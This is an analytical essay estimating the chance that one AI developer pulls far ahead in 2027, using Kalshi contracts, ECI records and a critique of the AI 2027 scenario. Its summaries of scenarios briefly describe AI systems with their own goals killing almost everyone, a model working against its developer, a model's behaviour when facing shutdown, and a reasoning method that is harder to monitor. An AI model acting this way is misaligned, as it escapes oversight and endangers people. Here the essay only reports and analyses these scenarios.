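In August 2026, traders on one Kalshi contract disagreed sharply with a panel of forecasters. The contract is on which company will have the top coding model on 31 December. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, that is the company with the highest Coding Average on LiveBench, a site that tests models on writing and completing code and regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. Companies that tie share the payout.

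Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in late August with a score of 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while the eight-member panel's median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Traders had been much less sure in March, when Prediction Hunt's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* had Anthropic at 37.8% and OpenAI at 19.8%.

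It is unclear whether the panel consisted of people. The article calls it an "AI jury", described as a group of experts from different fields, but names none of them. The panel's median of 36.7% is weak evidence that it consisted of language models. The median of eight forecasts is the average of the middle two, so it would end in .0 or .5 if all the forecasts were whole percentages. At least one forecast must therefore have included a decimal, which few people give, though somebody may have rescaled the answers afterwards. Whether or not the panel consisted of people, its past accuracy is unknown, and "experts disagree with the market" would be too strong a description.

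The panel's reasons are more useful than its numbers. Seven of the eight members thought the most likely upset was a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, OpenAI's brand for coding models. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi hadn't listed would win, in which case all nine listed contracts would pay nothing. This was plausible because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with a model it had adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

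OpenAI did release a new model a week later, but it was GPT-6 Astra, not a Codex version of GPT-5.6. The evidence since then tends to support the traders' view, because Anthropic's models mostly did better on the autumn's other coding tests. But LiveBench uses shorter tasks than those tests, so OpenAI could still come first there.

The result on 31 December won't show whether the traders or the panel forecast better. If Anthropic wins, the squared error is 0.16 for the traders and 0.42 for the panel. If it loses, the errors are 0.36 and 0.12. Even if the traders' 60% was exactly the right probability, it would take about 60 independent questions with a disagreement this large to show with reasonable confidence that they forecast better.

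### Why no price gives the size of a lead

There seems to be no published probability that one company will be at least six months ahead in 2027, whether from Polymarket, Kalshi, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, or the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Most published forecasts are about which company will be first. For example, Drew reports that Google DeepMind is the favourite in two Manifold markets, where people bet play money.

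A probability of being first can't be turned into a probability of being far ahead without knowing how large the gaps between companies tend to be. Suppose that traders gave a company a 70% chance of having the top ECI score on some future date. Suppose also that the difference between its score and its best rival's follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. Then

chance of being first = Φ(m ÷ s) = 70%

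chance of leading by at least 7 points = Φ((m − 7) ÷ s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The first equation fixes only the ratio of m to s, at about 0.52. The table shows how much the second answer depends on s.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Average difference | Chance of being first | Chance of leading by 7 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.0 | 70% | 0.1% |
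| 5 points | 2.6 | 70% | 19% |
| 10 points | 5.2 | 70% | 43% |

The same price could therefore mean that a large lead is almost impossible or has a nearly 50% chance. Arena contracts are even harder to interpret because Arena points don't convert into months.

Other contracts come closer to measuring the size of a lead, but still don't measure it. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* covers a Polymarket contract on second place, which is still a rank. Another, in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, pays if the top score reaches a set level, whichever company owns the model. Kalshi can write such a contract for a single company's models under the terms in Kalshi's *AISPIKE*. But even a full set of these for every company would not show how large the gap between companies is likely to be. If Google and Anthropic each had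 a 50% chance of reaching 1,600, the prices would be the same whether the two would reach it together or only one would. Traders would need a contract on the difference itself, such as "the best company's ECI score is at least 7 points above any other company's on 31 December 2027".

One published forecast concerns the gap between open-weight and closed models. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a company blog post, fits a straight line to the shrinking lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis index since summer 2024 and extends it until the lag reaches zero. If the forecast came true, no closed model would be ahead of the best open one. That looks unlikely, because on 18 November every open-weight model was at least 4 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

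Benaich also publishes predictions each year and grades them afterwards. He marked an earlier prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 as correct because DeepSeek released R1. But R1 scored 3 points below o1 on the ECI, so the prediction would have been wrong by that measure when R1 came out. A question about a gap in 2027 would need to specify its measure and date as carefully as the Arena contracts do.

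## Scenario forecasts that name one leader

Some scenario forecasts cover how far ahead the leader will be, which prediction-market contracts don't. A scenario forecast describes the future as one detailed sequence of events, so its authors have to decide where each company stands. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. A single American company leads for most of the story. *AI 2027* gives no probability for that lead, and Lifland now expects a closer race.

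In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By December they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people probably stay in control.

### Where the lead comes from

The leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional. In an aside in the late 2025 section, the authors explain that they invented it to avoid singling out a real company and that they imagine the others to be "3–9 months behind", but they give no argument there for that range. The scenario has five research supplements, on timelines, takeoff speed, compute, AI goals and security, but none on the distance between companies.

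The range could describe how spread out the rivals are. If so, the nearest one is three months behind, and OpenBrain is not well ahead by the six-month standard. The range could also express uncertainty about how far behind the nearest rival is, in which case OpenBrain may or may not be well ahead. The phrase "the others" fits the first reading slightly better.

Later in the scenario, in early 2026, several competitors' public models match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which it has already been using for its own research. In July 2027, its American rivals release systems that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. The real lag may be shorter than these six months, because the comparison is between OpenBrain's internal model and its rivals' released ones, and the rivals presumably have better models in-house too.

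OpenBrain's chips don't explain its lead, because its nearest rival could have almost as many. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and all American companies together have 70%, so its domestic rivals have 50%. Dean (2025) projects in the supplement *Compute Forecast* that the largest two or three developers will each use 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

The story relies instead on OpenBrain's AI systems speeding up its research more than its rivals' systems speed up theirs. But that feedback can't explain why OpenBrain was ahead to begin with, and in the simple model of a lead, an otherwise identical follower with the same feedback stays the same number of months behind.

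Lifland explained the head start in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the natural default was to assume it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the number of leading companies would have required changes throughout the story, so the authors did not change it.

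The lead thus reflects conditions in early 2024, around the end of the year GPT-4 spent alone at the top of the ECI, rather than a forecast made in 2025 that one company would break away.

### What the lead does in the plot

The most important gap in the story is between OpenBrain and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that stands in for several real ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba in a note.

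| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | China pools its AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model |
| February 2027 | Obtains Agent-2 by theft | The United States tightens security and launches cyberattacks |
| August 2027 | Two months behind | American officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres and attack Chinese ones |
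| October 2027 | Two months behind | A committee votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against OpenBrain |
| November 2027 | Three months behind | China offers major concessions for a pause, and the United States refuses |

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. One argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could hand China the lead. A month later, DeepCent is three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders use the wider lead as a reason to continue, asking the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

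In the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, but research has become so fast that its models are weaker by more than one product release. OpenBrain's algorithms improve 10 times as fast in June 2027 as they would with people alone, and 25 times as fast in August. At those speeds, two months bring as much algorithmic progress as 20 to 50 months would at the ordinary pace.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander writes that if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres, or the two countries might make a deal. His argument requires only a short American lead over China, so it would apply equally if three American companies were tied.

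In the more hopeful ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer method, but its lead also gives it only a few months to spare. Lifland said the authors tried to write a version with a longer pause and couldn't make it realistic. Their own recommendation is very different from either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

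### What the story supports

*AI 2027* gives very different levels of support to three conclusions a reader might draw: that some company will be first, that one company will be far ahead, and that OpenAI will be the one far ahead.

If any company automates AI research, one will almost certainly do so before the others, if only by a week, so that part of a scenario forecast needs little argument. Being first does not guarantee that the company will have time to use its advantage.

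The authors assume a lead of some months and describe how automated research could make it more powerful. They have not argued that one company will be far ahead. Their scenario is useful for thinking about what would follow if one company were ahead, but it is weak evidence that one will be.

AI 2027 doesn't claim that OpenBrain is OpenAI, although many details point that way. A chart of training runs shows OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, followed by OpenBrain's Agent-1. OpenBrain calls its written rules for the model a "Spec", and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that OpenAI uses this word, while Anthropic uses "Constitution". OpenBrain's safety plan comes from two researchers who led a safety team at OpenAI. Dean's supplement assumes, as an illustration, that OpenAI will lead in 2027.

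A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that the story erases every competitor except OpenAI and so favours OpenAI and the United States. "Erases" is too strong, since the rivals hold half of the world's compute and release competing products, but they make almost no decisions that affect the plot. The claim that the story favours OpenAI is also doubtful, because OpenBrain ignores repeated warnings and, in one ending, loses control of its AI.

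It would have been a mistake anyway to read the story as a forecast that OpenAI would lead. Google led the ECI when *AI 2027* came out, according to Epoch's later estimates, and the lead passed from one company to another five times between then and early September 2026.

### Stories with a different race

The AI Futures Project has since published a scenario with a closer race. Steven Veld, a researcher on a mentoring programme, wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) with help from the *AI 2027* team. It assumes that several companies will keep competing for the lead, as they seemed to be doing at the start of 2026. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 a month behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent is more than six months behind.

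In this scenario, the race doesn't stay close for long. OpenBrain switches to a faster but less transparent method of machine reasoning. Elaris holds back because it finds the method harder to monitor, and it falls further behind despite having more compute. NeuroMorph withdraws a model that caused four deaths in a hospital, then more than doubles the share of its compute that goes to safety. By August, OpenBrain's lead is growing.

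OpenBrain then loses the lead. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, the government orders OpenBrain to shut down its best model, and the President forces the company to sell most of its compute to Elaris. In November, China overtakes the United States for the first time, helped by a model stolen from OpenBrain.

Veld's scenario also changes how OpenBrain's model behaves when it faces a shutdown, along with several smaller assumptions, so the closer race can't explain the whole difference in outcome. Still, it shows that a story about one leader can leave out mergers, safety decisions and government orders. These can all change who leads, and they don't follow from who had the best model in January.

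In the AXRP interview, Lifland listed other effects of a closer race. Companies would have less time to keep their best models to themselves, so the public would see models closer to the frontier. They would race each other as well as China, which could make them less careful. Power would be less likely to end up with one company, although a government that favoured one developer could help it crush competitors whose models were just as good.

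CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes both futures in which one actor dominates and futures in which many compete. It also varies whether AI research speeds up sharply or progress levels off. Together, these variables produce five core scenarios, each with two possible endings. Readers can compare the scenarios to see what a dominant actor would change. But a scenario's inclusion doesn't make it likely, and having five scenarios doesn't mean each has a 20% chance.

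In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner names a country, the United States, as the leader. He expects the US government to start a national project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, and he compares it with the Manhattan Project. He argues that a US lead over China of a year or two would leave much more room to handle the dangers than a lead of a month or two.

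His forecast therefore gives little reason to expect one company to pull ahead of the others. The United States could be a year ahead of China even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were level with each other. If the government brought the companies together in one project, their ranking would matter even less.

### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

Each step in a scenario can be likely while the whole scenario is unlikely. Suppose that a story has four steps, each with a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. (The steps and percentages here are invented.)

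| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do nearly all the coding at the leading developers | 70% | 70% |
| Research there becomes several times faster | 70% | 49% |
| One company gets six months ahead | 70% | 34% |
| The government backs that company against its rivals | 70% | 24% |

A reader who finds every step convincing should still give the whole scenario only about a one in four chance of coming true. The steps depend on each other, so it would be wrong to multiply their four unconditional probabilities.

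The chance that one company gets six months ahead is higher than 34%, because that could also happen without the first two steps, for example if a rival's training run failed. If the chance of such a lead is 10% when either step doesn't happen, the total rises to 39% (0.49 × 70% + 0.51 × 10%). A low probability for the whole story therefore doesn't refute its claim about the lead, which needs a separate estimate.

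Choosing the most likely event at every point creates a different problem. In the interview, Lifland described a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A month-by-month story written this way would never include it, because it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance that it happens at least once from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the authors should probably have included more surprises.

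On the ECI, the leading company has lost first place at a rate of about 21% a month. The leader will probably keep its place in any single month, so a scenario written by choosing the likeliest outcome each month will have the same leader all year. The chance of the leader actually keeping first place all year is about 6% if that rate stays constant, or 16% using the lower rate at which OpenAI has lost the lead. OpenBrain's long lead may partly result from writing the scenario one month at a time, though the story is also about internal models, whose order may change less often than the public ranking.

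### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982 and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations.

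A break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the version with the invasion and 0.14% for the version that didn't mention one. The invasion gave them a cause, which made the break easier to believe. Each forecaster saw only one version, so they can't have taken the simpler one to mean "a break without an invasion".

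*AI 2027* supplies causes of this kind throughout. OpenBrain trains its AI to speed up its research, and the faster research gives it the lead. These links may be correct, but a reader who finds them convincing can easily become more confident in the detailed story than in the simpler claim that some company will be six months ahead.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reports that each group thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win. He found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season.

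Experts have this problem too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, including whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the separate outcomes rose until they added up to well over 100%, although only one outcome could happen. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, apparently because they were good at finding reasons why almost any future might happen. These experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

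Reading Veld's scenario after *AI 2027* therefore only partly solves the problem. It makes a close race easier to imagine, but the reader may then overestimate the probability of both kinds of race. Readers can check for this by adding their probabilities for "one company is six months ahead" and "no company is six months ahead", which must total 100%.

None of these experiments used a story about AI, so they don't show how much *AI 2027* changes its readers' expectations. Some readers may also be right to raise their estimate of a large lead after reading a scenario. For example, a reader who had never considered that AI could speed up AI research has learned of a real way a developer could gain such a lead.

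### The authors' case, and how the lead has held up

*AI 2027* defends its detailed approach mainly by arguing that vague forecasts are hard to test or improve. It says that writing out a complete path made its authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and lets others check later who was right. The authors held about 25 tabletop exercises, received comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland accepts that each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. He recalls that the authors gave one detail, the exact goals that the AI systems develop, only about a 10% or 20% chance.

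Inventing OpenBrain also seems reasonable, because naming a real company would have amounted to predicting that it would hide dangerous models from the public and overrule its own safety staff. But a forecast about a fictional leader is hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI falls behind, a reader can decide that OpenBrain represented Anthropic.

AI 2027 also tries to limit overconfidence in other ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story roughly follows the most likely timing, while their median dates for human-level AI were later. Lifland said that the two endings were partly meant to stop readers from thinking the authors were sure of disaster. The endings differ in their safety outcomes, but they split only in October 2027, when OpenBrain has been ahead for about two years, and both have the same American leader.

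*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors' assessment of their own scenario, estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was running at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure doesn't show whether the scenario was right about the lead, because progress could be slower than predicted whether the companies were level or one was far ahead. The successes the authors list from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which include export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, don't show this either. They were predictions about technology, spending and policy, and none was about how far apart companies would be.

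In the interview, Lifland said he now thinks a close race is more likely and that the authors could probably have foreseen it. OpenAI was ahead early on, he said, mainly because it started using much more compute before others did. If the authors had guessed that compute would not stay concentrated in one company, they could have predicted a close race.

The estimates for 2025 support him. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave OpenBrain 2.5 million H100 equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year, so the scenario's power figure was almost exactly right and its chip count was about 50% higher than OpenAI's. But Epoch thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably both led on compute in 2025, so the scenario was more accurate about the largest developer's size than about its lead over the others.

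The scenario's assumed gap between American companies has mostly been larger than the gap between their public models. Between the scenario's publication and September 2026, new leading models led by at least three months on the ECI only in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's lead reached about five months. The scenario's estimate of China's lag has been much more accurate. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and the measured lag of Chinese models that July was between about four and seven months.

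Public scores can't settle the matter, because in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. Anthropic did the same for a while in the spring of 2026, so the scenario was right that a company could keep the most advanced models hidden. But one company staying ahead for years looks much less likely now than it did in early 2024.

### Questions to ask about any scenario

A few questions help to separate what a scenario claims about the lead from everything else in the story.

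- **How far behind is the nearest rival, and on what date?** A lead over China, or over "the others", doesn't answer this.
- **Which models is the author comparing?** A leader's internal model will look months ahead of a rival's released one even if the two companies are level.
- **What put the leader in front?** More chips or a secret method can be checked against evidence. A lead that is there on the first page may only reflect who was ahead when the author started writing.
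- **What do the rivals do?** If they release nothing important for a year, the leader may be staying ahead only because the author has stopped writing about them.
- **Would the ending change if the nearest rival were one month behind?** If it would, the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed lead.
- **How likely is the lead by itself?** Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer of these errors when they counted cases out of 100 instead of estimating percentages. A reader can do the same by imagining 100 versions of 2027, including those where the rest of the story never happens, and counting how many have one company six months ahead.

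## A worked estimate for 2027

There is about a 10% chance that one firm will be at least 7 ECI points ahead of every other firm on 31 December 2027, and about a 43% chance that a lead that large will open at some point during the year. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely leaders, with Google third. Some inputs are counts from public data and others are judgements, so anyone with newer data or different judgements can redo the steps.

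### Fixing the question

A developer counts as well ahead if it leads by at least 7 points on the ECI, which is six months of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. The threshold stays at 7 points even if that rate changes, so that forecasters can't choose a convenient rate afterwards.

The drawback is that 7 points may represent less than six months of progress by the end of 2027. The top score was 153.1 on 1 December 2025 and about 174 a year later, if the scores reported for November are comparable with the older ones. At that rate of about 21 points a year, 7 points represent four months of progress, and six months of progress would be 10.5 points.

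Access restrictions can also decide who leads. Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when only cyber defenders could use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* covers the June dispute that took the leading model out of use shortly after its release. A workable rule is to count a model from the first day ordinary customers can use it, and to keep counting it even if someone later suspends it, as Epoch's data do.

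### How often a 7-point gap has opened

The count starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models and the frontier began to move faster. Over the roughly 720 days from then until 1 September 2026, one firm was at least 7 points ahead in Epoch AI's data on 34 days, all in the single episode that followed o1. So the chance of such a gap on any given day was about 5%.

The chance of seeing one at some time in a year is much higher. One episode in about two years is a rate of 0.5 a year. If episodes arrive independently and at a constant rate, then

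chance of at least one episode in a year = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%

Both figures depend heavily on the bar, as a recount of the same 720 days with other bars shows.

| Bar | Episodes | Days above the bar | Chance on a given day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 81 | 11% | 78% |
| 6 points | 2 | 46 | 6% | 63% |
| 7 points | 1 | 34 | 5% | 39% |
| 8 points | 0 | 0 | – | – |

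Extending the count to 1 December 2026 adds 90 days and one uncertain case. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a reported score of about 174, apparently 8 points above OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, which Lee had put at 166 in September. That gap would have lasted eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, or one day if Gemini 4 Carbon scored above 167.

The November gap may not be real, because the two scores come from different editions of the index and Epoch changed its method between them. Excluding the gap leaves one episode in 2.2 years, which implies a 4% chance that one developer is well ahead on a given day and a 36% chance that this happens at some point in a year. Counting the gap as a second episode raises those chances to about 5% and 59%. A full ECI table from December, with every model scored by the same method, would show whether the gap was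 real.

Even if the count is right, the estimate is very uncertain. One episode in 2.2 years gives a 90% interval of 0.02 to 2.1 episodes a year for the underlying rate, so the chance of at least one in 2027 could be anywhere from 2% to 88%. The calculations below start from 5% for a given day and 38% for the year, but other kinds of evidence can easily outweigh these figures.

### Who leads at the end of the year

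The simplest forecast of the leader is each firm's share of past days in first place. That share changes completely with the period.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 to 3 September 2026 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 12 September 2024 to 1 December 2026 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| 9 June to 1 December 2026 | 42% | 58% | 0% |

(The last two rows split the days since 17 November equally, because OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly tied.)

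The last row depends heavily on which edition of Epoch AI's scores is used. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, and using that order would raise OpenAI's share since 9 June from 42% to 90%.

The hazard rate gives another way to forecast the leader. Up to September 2026, OpenAI lost first place about 0.15 times per month of leading, and its rivals lost it 0.61 times per month. If those rates continued, OpenAI's long-run share of days would be

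0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.15) = 80%

This necessarily matches OpenAI's share in the first row because both come from the same record. The estimated hazard rate also implies that the advantage of already being first shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.76), or roughly half, every month. Almost none of it is left after a year, so knowing which company is first at the end of 2026 barely helps to predict which will be first at the end of 2027.

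On Arena, first place changes less often. In DeFi Rate's list of settled contracts, the leading company changed twice in 14 month-to-month steps. At that rate, the chance of no change in twelve months is (12/14)¹², or about 16%. Two changes are again very little evidence, so the monthly chance of a change could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the chance of a year without one anywhere from under 1% to 73%.

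Google's chance of being first on Arena at the end of 2027 is much higher than 16%, because a company can lose the lead and win it back. If three companies were equally good at taking first place from each other, today's leader would also be first a year later 37% of the time. If only two companies traded the lead, the figure would be 51%.

The favourite to lead differs between the two measures because the ECI gives credit for solving problems that other models fail, while Arena's voters mostly send requests that several models can handle. Leaving out Arena's correction for style, as the betting contracts do, also helps models whose answers are long or well formatted. OpenAI usually leads the ECI but has not recently led Arena, so each measure needs its own forecast, and an average of the two records would not be a forecast of either.

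### A simulation that joins the two questions

The counts above treat the size of the gap and the identity of the leader separately. A simulation can produce both from the same assumptions:

1. Let the whole industry's capability rise along a common trend.
2. Give each firm a deviation from the trend. Each month, part of the old deviation fades and a new random shock arrives.
3. Let each firm release its current best model at random intervals. Between releases, its public score stays where it was.
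4. Record the leader and the gap on every day of 2027.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each event happens.

In symbols, firm i's capability in month t is

Cᵢ(t) = a + b × t + dᵢ(t), with dᵢ(t) = ρ × dᵢ(t − 1) + shock

Here a is the starting level, b is the trend's monthly rise, and ρ is the fraction of the deviation that remains after each month. If a deviation halves every four months, ρ is 0.84.

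Most of the inputs are from Epoch's September data. The distances and spreads below come from comparing each firm's best public model with Epoch's trend line at the start of each quarter from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Input | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance below the trend | 1.1 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | The firm leads less often |
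| Spread around that average (standard deviation) | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.7 points | Large gaps become much more common |
| Time between new personal bests | 2.4 months | 2.2 months | 3.2 months | The firm's score is out of date more often, and the order changes less often |
| Half-life of a deviation | 3–6 months | 3–6 months | 3–6 months | Leads last longer |

(The half-life is a judgement, taken from how fast rivals closed OpenAI's lead in 2023.)

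The common trend lifts every firm equally, so it affects the gap only through the timing of releases. A three-month-old model is 3.5 points behind the trend when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and 7 points behind when it gains 28. Faster progress would therefore produce more 7-point gaps even if firms trailed each other by the same number of months as they do now.

The spreads already include the effect of release dates. To avoid counting that effect twice, anyone running the simulation should shrink the random shocks until the simulated *public* scores vary about as much as the real ones.

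A formula gives the simulation's long-run answer for the simplest case, in which three firms have the same average and the same spread s. The chance that the best is at least 7 points above the second is

3 × ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x − 7/s)² dx

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a value. With a spread of 2 points the chance is 0.2%. With 3 points it is 4%, with 4 points 11%, and with 5 points 19%. Doubling the spread from 2 points to 4 multiplies the chance by about fifty, so it deserves more care than any other input.

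For the spreads in the table, the formula gives at most about 2%, compared with 5% counted from the record. A bell curve almost never produces a jump like o1, when one firm had a new training method that its rivals lacked. The simulation therefore needs an occasional large shock, for example one every two years that puts a random firm 5 points ahead and then fades like any other deviation. The 5% from the record includes such a jump, so it is the better estimate for an ordinary year, although it is based on only one case.

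The averages for 2025 and early 2026 put OpenAI 3.5 points above both rivals, but they probably shouldn't carry over to 2027 unchanged, because Anthropic has since caught up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still running, nostalgebraist (2024) argued this autumn that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist thinks it is now faster than OpenAI's.

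How much faster Anthropic has improved than OpenAI depends on the starting date. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic's best model scored 150.0 and OpenAI's 150.3. A year later both scored about 174, so neither had gained on the other. But less than three weeks after that starting date, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1. Measured from that release, Anthropic gained 24 points and OpenAI 19. Even if Anthropic kept gaining 5 points a year on OpenAI from today's tie, it would be 5 points ahead at the end of 2027, short of the bar.

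### If AI-led research starts to widen gaps

All these figures assume that 2027 resembles the past two years. If AI-led research made leads grow, large gaps would be much more likely. A simple formula covers both possibilities:

P = (1 − q) × p₀ + q × p₁

Here q is the probability that AI-led research widens the gaps between firms in 2027, p₀ is the chance of a 7-point gap on 31 December if it doesn't, and p₁ is the chance if it does.

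The record gives p₀ = 5%. For p₁, suppose two firms are level, then one starts to gain 28 points a year while the other continues to gain 14. The leader needs six months to get 7 points ahead. If the change is equally likely to come on any day of 2027, it comes early enough half the time, so p₁ is about 50%.

The remaining input, q, has to be a judgement, and it depends on two conditions. AI systems would have to speed up research a lot, and the speed-up would have to be much greater at one firm than at the others. A chance of 75% for the first and 20% for the second gives q = 15%.

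The evidence for a large speed-up has become much stronger. METR investigated research inside Anthropic this autumn, and thezvi summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate includes unreleased models, and thezvi concedes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

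nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. Training models to reason at length about doubled OpenAI's rate of progress in 2024, and the same gain may simply have reached Anthropic a year later. On that account the acceleration is a one-off that closed a gap, and q should be lower.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that people still limit the pace. OpenAI estimates in its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share is 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of an imminent takeoff. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that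 OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

These sources disagree about the first factor, how much AI speeds up research. The second factor matters more for a lead, and the best evidence about it is that OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI at the end of November. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, then either OpenAI must have sped up too or Anthropic used its extra speed to catch up. Neither suggests that gaps are growing, though in the second case a gap could open if Anthropic kept the same relative pace.

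With q = 15%, p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 50%, the formula gives 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 50% = 12%. The next table keeps p₀ at 5% and varies q and p₁.

| q (judgement) | p₁ = 25% | p₁ = 50% | p₁ = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 30% | 11% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | 15% | 28% | 40% |

Someone who thinks the gap is as likely as not to widen should give a 7-point lead a probability of 15% to 40%. To go above 50%, a forecaster would need to be nearly sure of both the mechanism and its timing, or have reason to think one firm is already pulling ahead in private.

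The same formula works for the other events. In an ordinary year, the chance of a 7-point gap at some time is 38%. In a year of widening gaps, the faster pace produces a 7-point gap in half of the cases, and the other half still have the ordinary 38% chance, for a total of 69%. Weighting the two kinds of year by their probabilities gives 0.85 × 38% + 0.15 × 69% = 43%.

A gap that lasts six months is far less likely. The one past episode lasted 34 days. If that is the average length, only e^(−183/34), or 0.5%, of episodes reach six months. But a single case is a poor guide to the average, and a standard correction for this raises the figure to 34 ÷ (34 + 183) = 16%. An episode must also begin by early July to last six months within 2027, which rules out about half of episodes. At 0.45 episodes a year, the ordinary chance is then between 0.1% and 3.5%, say 2%.

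Even in a year of widening gaps, a firm that starts level with its rivals has little time to pull well ahead. At twice their pace, it gains a 7-point lead after six months, too late to hold it for another six before the year ends. At three times their pace, it needs three months, so the speed-up would have to begin before April. A chance of about 10% in such a year seems fair, which makes the overall estimate 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 10%, or roughly 3%.

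There is no count on which to base the probability of a lead that rivals can never close. The gains from using AI to speed up AI research would have to outpace the spread of knowledge for so long that even a rival with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips could not recover. Assuming a 5% chance of this in a year when gaps widen, the overall probability is a little under 1%.

### Withheld models and pauses

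Two adjustments remain, because the ECI covers only models that outsiders can test.

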